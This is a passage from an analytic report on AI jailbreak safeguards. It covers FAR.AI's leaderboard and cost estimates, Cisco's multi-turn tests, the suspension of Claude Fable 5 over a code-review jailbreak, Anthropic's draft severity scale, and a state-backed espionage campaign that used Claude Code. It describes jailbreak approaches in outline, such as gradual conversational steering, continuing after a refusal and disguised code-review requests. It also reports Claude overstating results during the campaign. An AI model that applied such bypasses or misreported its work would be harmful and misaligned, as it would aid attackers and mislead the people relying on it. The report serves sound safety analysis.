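| Explosives | $164 | $316 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | 0% | 0% | 88% |

All the companies had evidently filtered biology requests, and random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any model. Expert search found ten on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, though Grok 4.5 was at least about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. But how often a model blocks plain requests does not reliably predict how well it resists disguised ones. Grok blocked far more chemistry requests than explosives requests, yet chemistry was its easiest domain to break.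 Fable 5 blocked every request at this stage, while GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost no chemistry requests but still resisted every attack, so its other layers must have stopped them.

The biology result may also make the models look safer than they are. FAR.AI's automated graders agreed with human reviewers on 89% of 600 answers overall, but they missed a third of the biology answers that the reviewers considered successful jailbreaks. If they missed a third of every technique's successes, a technique that worked on all 72 biology requests would get credit for only about 48, short of the 54 it needed. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 passed. Still, finding no jailbreaks is weaker evidence of safety in biology than in cyber, where the graders missed 11%. Missed successes are unlikely to explain the clean results for Anthropic and OpenAI, because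 the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 randomly chosen answers from the two companies' slightly older models.

The $58 cost for Grok is an average, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on the random search by the 63 jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower figure of $24 for cyberattacks, which is presumably also an average. An attacker who wants one jailbreak and has to confirm that it is reliable would spend about $206 in that domain. The post also says that $58 was enough to draw harmful information from Grok in every domain, but this can't mean a universal jailbreak in every domain, since the search found none for biology.

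### Why a failed search gives only a lower bound

FAR.AI couldn't calculate an average cost for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no successes to divide by. It could only estimate how rare successes must be. If a share f of all combinations are universal jailbreaks, the chance that N random ones include none is

(1 − f)^N.

If 0.3% of combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand combinations work, and that a random searcher would need more than 330 tries on average. Based on the cost of each test, it estimates that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200 on average. The real figure could be $20,000 or $2 million, or the pool might contain no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI gives the same minimum for every model and domain in which it found nothing,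 so the figure doesn't show whether Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is safer than Grok in biology.

The minimum also applies only to someone who draws at random from FAR.AI's pool. The test left out adaptive attacks because they would have cost too much across so many requests, though FAR.AI acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The omitted attacks include Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers. A success rate of zero can also be misleading. FAR.AI's *Model Evaluation* page describes an earlier experiment, from 2025, with several layers of filters, in which conventional attacks never succeeded but an attack that beat the layers one by one succeeded on 71% of the test scenarios.

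The dollar figures probably understate what most attackers would pay, though, because they cover only the price of the queries. FAR.AI already had the software and sent several hundred thousand prompts. An ordinary customer would have to build the software and avoid having their account closed. The figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

### Moving to another provider

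The comparison matters because of displacement, the movement of refused users to other providers. FAR.AI argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others, and will either find one that gives way, settle for something less harmful, or attract enough attention for someone to intervene. If attackers can move freely, the protection against them is only as good as that of the weakest model that can do what they want. Suppose that a task needs capability c, that model i has capability cᵢ, and that breaking it costs kᵢ. The attacker's cost is then

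min kᵢ, taken over all models with cᵢ ≥ c.

If all four models can answer a chemistry question well enough, the attacker pays $102, the price for Grok. Anthropic could make Fable 5 ten times harder to break without changing that price. If SpaceXAI repaired Grok, the cost would rise to $307, the price for Gemini. It would exceed $14,200 only if Google also repaired Gemini. For a task that only Fable 5 can do, the cost is already above $14,200, regardless of Grok's weaknesses. Strong safeguards are therefore most valuable on the most capable model, because users it refuses cannot get equally good help elsewhere.

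F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, publishes its own index of resistance to jailbreaks alongside average scores on general benchmarks. *Adversarial Tales* (F5 Labs, 2026) reports that in July the latest flagship models had fairly similar benchmark scores, roughly 38% to 53%, but security scores ranging from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (F5 Labs, 2026) reports that Fable 5 entered the August ranking at the top for both, with a benchmark score of 59.9%, while Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom. Someone who leaves Fable 5 for a weaker model loses some capability, but for many tasks the loss may be small. General benchmarks are only a rough guide to this loss because they don't measure skill at making weapons or breaking into computers.

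There is little direct evidence that refused users switch providers. Each company sees only its own logs, and nobody seems to have followed the same people from one provider to another. The most active poster in the 2023 forum data did adapt jailbreaks from OpenAI's models to Google's Bard, so techniques can be reused across providers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, describes cells of the terrorist group Boko Haram training one another to jailbreak chatbots. That is evidence that dangerous users work to overcome refusals, but not that they switch providers.

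Some users may choose the most capable model instead of the one with the weakest safeguards. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. OpenAI banned accounts involved. It isn't known whether these people tried other chatbots before or afterwards.

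FAR.AI's researchers provide the clearest documented case of switching models. They wanted AI models to rate how harmful their test requests were, but proprietary models often refused, so they used open-weight models instead.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Users can retrain the model to stop refusing, and they face no company filters, logs or account bans. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies, a researcher at the UK's AISI, reports progress on closed models but much less against attackers who can change the weights.

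In its test, FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests, as well as the answers on which the grading rubrics were based. An answer from Grok or Gemini met the rubric if it contained half of the harmful details that DeepSeek had already supplied. Anyone satisfied with that much detail could have got it from DeepSeek without using any of the four commercial models. FAR.AI didn't check how accurate the answers were, so this doesn't prove that DeepSeek would be equally useful for a real weapon. But it does make a count of jailbreaks a poor measure of capability gain, the extra help an attacker gets beyond what is already available.

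Some open-weight models resist jailbreak prompts well. Nemotron-3 Ultra and Qwen3.5 scored 94.65 and 93.18 in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), close to Claude Opus 5 at 94.68. However, those scores measure resistance to prompts and would offer little assurance once someone had retrained the model. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, scored only 46.58 on security in July, although its benchmark score of 51.1% was within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8's.

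Adversarial users also have alternatives beyond the four companies in FAR.AI's test. The BBC article *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) reported that the security firm Mindgard had jailbroken two Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Mindgard's founder said that once the jailbreak worked, the models would discuss any topic and suggest other harmful ones. Moonshot is reviewing the findings.

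### Cisco's tests with persistent users

Two days before FAR.AI launched its leaderboard, Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, gave a much less reassuring account of Claude and ChatGPT. Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from both, and from Gemini, within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around each model's restrictions. Amy Chang, who leads the research, told the Wall Street Journal that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

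Cisco and FAR.AI defined success differently. Cisco's researchers needed to obtain potentially dangerous answers, and could change their approach after each reply. FAR.AI required one fixed technique to work on at least 54 of 72 requests. A model could therefore give harmful answers to some requests under every one of the 1,500 combinations and still have no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test. Similarly, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to some requests in Franco's June test, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. Cisco's result is more relevant to someone with a single question, while FAR.AI's is more relevant to someone assessing a long weapons project.

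The attack success rate of up to 88% in Constantin's headline matches a figure in *Proprietary Problems*, an earlier Cisco study by Conley and Chang (2026), and is not a rate for biological weapons. The study tested 15 older models on many kinds of harm, without the filters a finished product might have. Across 6,986 multi-turn attacks, success rates ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Most models faced only five attacks in each category of harm, far too few to estimate any one model's rate for biology.

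That study is more useful for comparing single prompts with conversations. The attack success rate rose from 18.10% with single prompts to 73.35% in conversations for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. For Nova 2 Lite, it fell from about 34% to 7.89%. An attacker who fails with one approach may therefore do better to switch approaches than to switch providers.

A model's settings also affect how well its safeguards hold. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its rate in conversations from 88.30% to 43.47%. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning levels, so customers who choose a lower level may get weaker protection than the leaderboard suggests.

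Despite these differences, the tests broadly agree about which companies' models are weakest. In Cisco's conversations, attacks succeeded most often against versions of Grok and Gemini, while success rates against Claude models were among the lowest. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics, while Gemini had become worse. Several of these researchers also worked on the leaderboard, so the two sources are not fully independent.

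### Investment and the Minimal Standard

Davies's team measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which he calls a rough metric. The time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours across models from different providers. It also varied within a single model, from ten minutes for most harmful requests to about five hours for a narrow set of biological ones. Of two models released six months apart, the older took ten minutes to break and the newer took more than seven hours, though the team broke the older one with a public attack it already knew.

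He attributes the improvement to deliberate work by the companies, such as adding classifiers, rather than to the models becoming more intelligent. In a public attack competition that AISI ran with the security firm Grey Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly more robust. Despite the improvement, his team had broken every model it had tested. FAR.AI's results fit his explanation, since Anthropic and OpenAI had spent more than a year improving layered defences, and even Grok and Gemini held up in biology, where both had filters.

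If the gap comes from investment, other companies can close it. FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards to press them to do so. Under the standard, no known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds FAR.AI tested should reliably obtain practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI recommends that companies meet it by monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering inputs and outputs independently, training the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of jailbreaks. Companies already use these defences in commercial products, so FAR.AI considers failing the standard a choice. It suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard.

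Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because the standard covers only fixed attacks and a company could train its filters on those 67 techniques while remaining open to others. FAR.AI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and advises AI developers on their safeguards, which gives it expertise but also an interest in how people judge its work. A technical report from the research organisation GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, points out that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them between models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. The Minimal Standard addresses how to compare safeguards, but not how much stronger they should become.

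FAR.AI gave the four companies an unredacted report before publication, but none seems to have responded publicly. OpenAI did respond to the Wall Street Journal's investigation. A spokesperson said its safety measures had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release, but the July report predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Rankings can change quickly. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third, with a security score of 93.31. F5 and FAR.AI use different tests, so Grok 4.7 might still fail the Minimal Standard, but an attacker who had switched to Grok in July may have had to start looking for a weak model again.

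## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the severity scale that followed

FAR.AI and Cisco each set their own threshold for a successful jailbreak, and it mattered little whether the two agreed. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all its customers for almost three weeks. The jailbreak concerned software vulnerabilities, which attackers exploit and defenders look for so they can fix them. Afterwards, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and a list of the cyber requests that Fable's classifiers should block.

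### The launch and the first claims

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with what Anthropic calls the strongest safeguards it had yet applied to a model. When the classifiers flagged a request, the system normally passed it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's launch text, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback.

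Testers had already found a way past some of these safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, cites Fable's safety documentation, which disclosed that the UK AISI had developed a single-turn jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless maintains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. AISI's technique presumably unblocked too few kinds of cyber task to meet Anthropic's definition of universal.

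Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, an online figure known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny described a method involving several AI agents and said it had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted screenshots and what was supposedly Fable's system prompt.

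Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. The method coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which works on nearly all language models, but it did not disable the classifiers, which run separately. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and said it had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

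This reply relies on a narrow definition of "jailbreak" that counts only bypasses giving meaningful help with high-risk activities. Most researchers would also use the word for talking a model out of a refusal, and Anthropic itself had described jailbreaks as prompts that in effect persuade a model to disregard its constraints. Pliny may therefore have beaten one layer without obtaining anything the other layers were meant to protect. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked which outputs were genuine. The system prompt matters less, because Anthropic doesn't consider its disclosure a cybersecurity risk and publishes such prompts itself.

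Some experts accepted that the safeguards had failed. Schneier (2026) wrote on his security blog, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, that the restriction on cyberattacks had been bypassed within days, but offered no evidence of his own.

### The Amazon report and the directive

Hall blames the noise around Pliny's post for what the government did next. Anthropic and CNAS trace it instead to a finding by Amazon researchers, whose prompts led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model too.

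At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

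According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation and says that companies now need to consider whether they should have controls for establishing their users' nationality. Such controls would not have fixed the jailbreak, because if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American users could have kept their access to Fable 5 and still used the technique.

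The two sides describe the days before the directive differently. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had provided only "verbal evidence", though Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. The administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner".

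The government may have objected partly to how Anthropic had responded to the warning. On 15 June, Willison quoted a news report in which an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be an "attitude fix", so that people no longer felt dismissed. If that source was right, evidence that the jailbreak was minor would not have been enough to end the dispute.

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use it again. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, says they operate and defend critical infrastructure. For this model, the government relied on controlling who had access. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited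 to approved organisations.

### Which cyber requests Anthropic meant to block

After Fable's return, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. The list divides requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block all |
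| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

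The prohibited activities help attackers much more than defenders. Some, such as evading detection software, are also a regular part of defensive work, but Anthropic prohibits them because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks. In the high-risk class, whether a request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is asking and under what authority, which a classifier usually can't determine from the text.

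For vulnerability finding, the class also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that many widely available models could find, since knowing about them helps defenders more than attackers. It wants to block the discovery of very complex flaws that normally only top experts could find. But a user might give the model some code and ask it to look for problems in either case. An input classifier has to classify that request before the model has found anything. An output classifier can use the model's description of the flaw, but that description doesn't show whether another model would have found it.

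This makes ordinary code review an attractive place to look for a gap. The user needs no cipher or role play, and a provider can't block all code review without losing many of its customers. The Amazon technique seems to have relied on code review. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

The cyber classifiers also don't cover some related subjects, such as fraud, cheating in games and collecting data from websites. Separate classifiers cover some of these, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. Getting a model to help with a scam would therefore not count as a cyber jailbreak, however much harm it did.

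### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request about security has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Elementary decision theory shows why a provider might want such a margin. Suppose that a classifier estimates the probability p that a request is harmful. Blocking a harmless request has a cost B, and letting a harmful one through has a cost M. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected cost of letting the request through is greater, that is, when

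pM > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (B + M).

If blocking a harmless request is as bad as missing a harmful one, the provider should block requests that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad, it should block everything above 1%. The requests between 1% and 50% make up the margin, and most of them are harmless. The more damage a model could do, the worse it is to miss a harmful request, and the wider the margin should be.

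A wide margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a jailbreak cuts the classifier's estimate of the probability that a request is harmful to a tenth of its original value. A request that would have been rated 90% likely to be harmful is now rated 9%, so it passes if the blocking threshold is 50% but is still blocked if the threshold is 1%. At the 1% threshold, the jailbreak helps only with requests originally rated below 10%, most of which were harmless.

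Anthropic uses the safety margin to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request falls within the margin or, sometimes, in the ambiguous area beyond it. A narrow jailbreak does obtain dangerous help, and even a wide margin is useless against a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said on 30 June that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far had been minor.

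The margin leaves customers with fewer answers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test in which Fable's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, and its rank fell from second to 94th. The drop suggests that Fable refused about two in five questions, assuming it was equally likely to refuse questions it could answer and questions it couldn't.

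The loss is smaller when Opus 4.8 answers instead. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus was 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0%. If that is a simple average over all tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them, whereas Anthropic saw a fallback in 5% or fewer of ordinary sessions. People doing technical work evidently trigger a fallback more often than the average user.

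### How much the Amazon technique unlocked

Anthropic's main argument is that the technique gave an attacker nothing new. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones could identify them too, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic names, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. In its earlier statement, Anthropic had described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass.

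That is good evidence that these particular answers were not dangerous, but it doesn't show how much the technique could have unlocked. Someone who gets Fable 5 to find simple flaws in one program might use the same approach on another program with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its post doesn't describe testing it on harder code. Finding known flaws is also a poor test of whether a model can discover new ones, since it may have read about the known ones in training.

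The code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability is the most awkward part of the finding for Anthropic. The company's first statement described only the identification of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's list of requests puts exploit development in the high-risk class, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Its exception for vulnerabilities that other models can find doesn't extend to exploits they can write. The model therefore seems to have produced something that the classifiers should have stopped under Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic can still call the jailbreak minor, because it counts some ambiguous behaviour as minor, but the answer apparently went further than the requests it classes as probably harmless.

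The government has not published its reasoning. One plausible reason for caution is that Fable 5 contains the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. If only the safeguards keep the public from using those abilities, officials might not want to wait until someone uses a bypass to find a truly dangerous flaw.

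Anthropic objects that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general rule, halt new releases by every leading company. The government's treatment of GPT-5.5 supports this objection. CNAS notes that AISI found a universal jailbreak for that model within six hours in April 2026, yet the government imposed no export control on it. The difference could be justified if GPT-5.5 is much less capable at hacking, but that would mean the government was judging the model's abilities at least as much as the severity of the jailbreak.

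Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic did not publish Amazon's report with its own account. They would need to see the code Amazon used and how Anthropic prompted the other models. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, which belongs to the same department that issued the directive, tested the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Poireault presents that phrase as CAISI's own description, but it comes from Anthropic's post, which doesn't quote CAISI directly. A judgement about the safeguards as a whole also doesn't show how serious this one gap was.

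### The new classifier and other measures

Anthropic trained an improved classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts or variations it tested. Even a 1% failure rate would give a user who tried a hundred times about a 63% chance of at least one success, if the tries were independent. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

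A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. So a user who repeats the Amazon request may still get an equivalent answer, unless Opus refuses. The new classifier does little to keep those flaws secret, but it is more useful for stopping people from applying the technique to flaws that Opus would miss.

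The retraining also made Fable 5 flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic's list classes as benign. The company gives no figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about the restrictions when the model first came out. The additional flags mostly affect programmers, because the technique resembled their ordinary work.

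Some other protections predated the dispute. Since the launch, Anthropic had kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, a policy that it says hurts it with customers. Without such records, a company that learns of a new technique can't check whether anyone has already used it.

Two of the new measures change how Anthropic receives reports of jailbreaks. Researchers can now submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme on HackerOne, the bug bounty company that hosted Anthropic's first private bounty. The earlier bounties were designed around universal jailbreaks, but this programme covers potential cyber jailbreaks in general, so a narrow one like Amazon's would presumably be eligible. Anthropic is also creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cause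 devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to help them test both. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that they can test those independently. If these arrangements had existed in early June, the government might have been able to compare Fable 5 with other models before deciding what to do.

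### The draft severity scale

The June dispute was partly about words such as "minor" and "narrow", which had no agreed meaning across the industry. Anthropic therefore began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

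An assessor starts by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Work at an expert's level, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
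| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who is already an expert in hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the user has to be at prompting language models. A technique that is very hard to carry out may still produce work that impresses an expert, and a trivial one may help only beginners. Capability gain is lower if the model lists twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert could pick out the two real ones, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

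Discoverability reflects how easy a weak point is to find, and ease of weaponisation reflects how easy it is to use again. A working jailbreak's severity score therefore rises when someone posts it on a forum, even though the model has become no weaker, and stays lower if a researcher reports it privately instead.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. The assessor may raise this level if the calculation seems to underestimate the danger, but may not lower it. One reason to raise it is a single output that is serious enough on its own, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. Other reasons include a weakness that will take a long time to repair and a jailbreak that becomes more dangerous in combination with others. The first exception is needed because adding scores could give a low total to a technique that exposed one catastrophic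 flaw but scored nothing for breadth, ease or discoverability.

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the calculation stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, meaning it is only informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software. In two of its examples, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model in December 2021 and gets it to discover the flaw when no other tool could. In the third, someone does the same with a present-day model. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing. The floor evidently applies only to a single assessment, and a later one can come out lower.

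This approach makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it also makes the severity rating of one company's jailbreaks depend on what its competitors release. If another developer published an open-weight model that could find the same complex vulnerabilities as Mythos 5, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that exposed them would lose most or all of its score for capability gain. The attacks might still do as much damage, or more, because more people could carry them out. A falling CJS level may therefore mean only that the danger has spread beyond the provider's control.

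According to Anthropic, other models could do everything the Amazon technique obtained from Fable 5. On that account, the technique's capability gain would be zero and its level CJS-0, and the assessor would never consider whether it worked on other programs. The result would be different if the assessor considered what the technique could obtain instead of what Amazon's researchers had shown. Anthropic defines capability gain as how far a single successful jailbreak takes an attacker. It isn't clear from that definition which reading is correct, so the government and Anthropic could both have used the scale in June and still disagreed.

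### Who should do the scoring

A provider that rates jailbreaks of its own products has an interest in low scores, especially when a high one might lead the government to withdraw the product. The rule against lowering a level only partly limits this conflict of interest, because the same assessor chooses the scores that set the minimum level. Capability gain is the most sensitive of these scores, because a zero on it stops the scoring and Anthropic selected and tested the rival models it used to judge the Amazon technique.

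Four days before Anthropic announced its plans for a scale, CNAS proposed giving the task to the government. Under its plan, CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them along with variants, test them on models from across the industry and rate their severity. Testing variants would show whether a technique worked more broadly than the first report suggested, a question the Amazon case left open.

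CNAS also recommends four axes. Three of them (universality, unlocks and diffusion) roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, records whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's scale doesn't measure depth separately, though depth could affect ease of weaponisation. Depth matters for hacking because an attack on a real system takes many steps, and a technique that fails after the first answer leaves most of the work to the attacker. Universality is wider than Anthropic's breadth because it counts jailbreaks that work across domains, such as hacking and biological weapons, while CJS covers only cyber tasks.

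Official ratings would also have problems. In June, the government acted without publishing its evidence, and CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls. CNAS wants a predictable process that matches the response to the risk, ranging from a simple repair to identity checks to a complete suspension. It leaves the final decision to the government and says only that the assessment should inform that decision.

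Anthropic has not replied directly to the objection about self-assessment. It describes the scale as an early draft and invites criticism from academics, companies and governments, and its promise to share information would let officials check some of its conclusions. Involving other companies only partly addresses the objection, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to Fable 5 through their cloud services and also lose business when the government suspends the model. However, Amazon reported the jailbreak that led to the suspension, so a commercial interest doesn't always stop a partner from reporting problems.

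### Developments since July

Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised scale or any results from the HackerOne programme. Without a list of scored reports, outsiders cannot tell whether researchers keep returning to code review or have found other gaps, or how often Anthropic has raised a score above the calculated floor.

The company has since narrowed the margin for biology requests too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes an update after which far fewer harmless requests trigger the classifier than at launch. The classifier still blocks dual-use and clearly harmful requests, along with a smaller band of probably harmless ones. Narrowing that band gives customers more useful answers, but it also makes it easier for a weakly disguised harmful request to get through.

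On 24 July, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have found a universal jailbreak. No reliable source appears to have confirmed this. Anthropic's objections to the June claim suggest that confirmation would require an independent tester to reproduce the outputs on the model in question with its classifiers running, and to show that one technique unblocked many kinds of harmful request. On the draft scale, the technique would still be CJS-0 if it provided nothing that existing tools could not, regardless of how many requests it unblocked or how widely people had shared it.

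## Two misuse campaigns found in providers' logs

Most people who attacked AI safeguards in bounties and published tests wanted prizes or research findings, but providers' logs also contain attempts by people who wanted the forbidden output itself. Two of the best-documented cases are an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and a network that Microsoft sued in December 2024. The spies hid their purpose from the model, and the network used credentials stolen from paying customers.

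### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

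Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The company based its estimate on the number, pace and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. Claude also claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

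Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, but the operators exploited the model's limited information about who was asking and why. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

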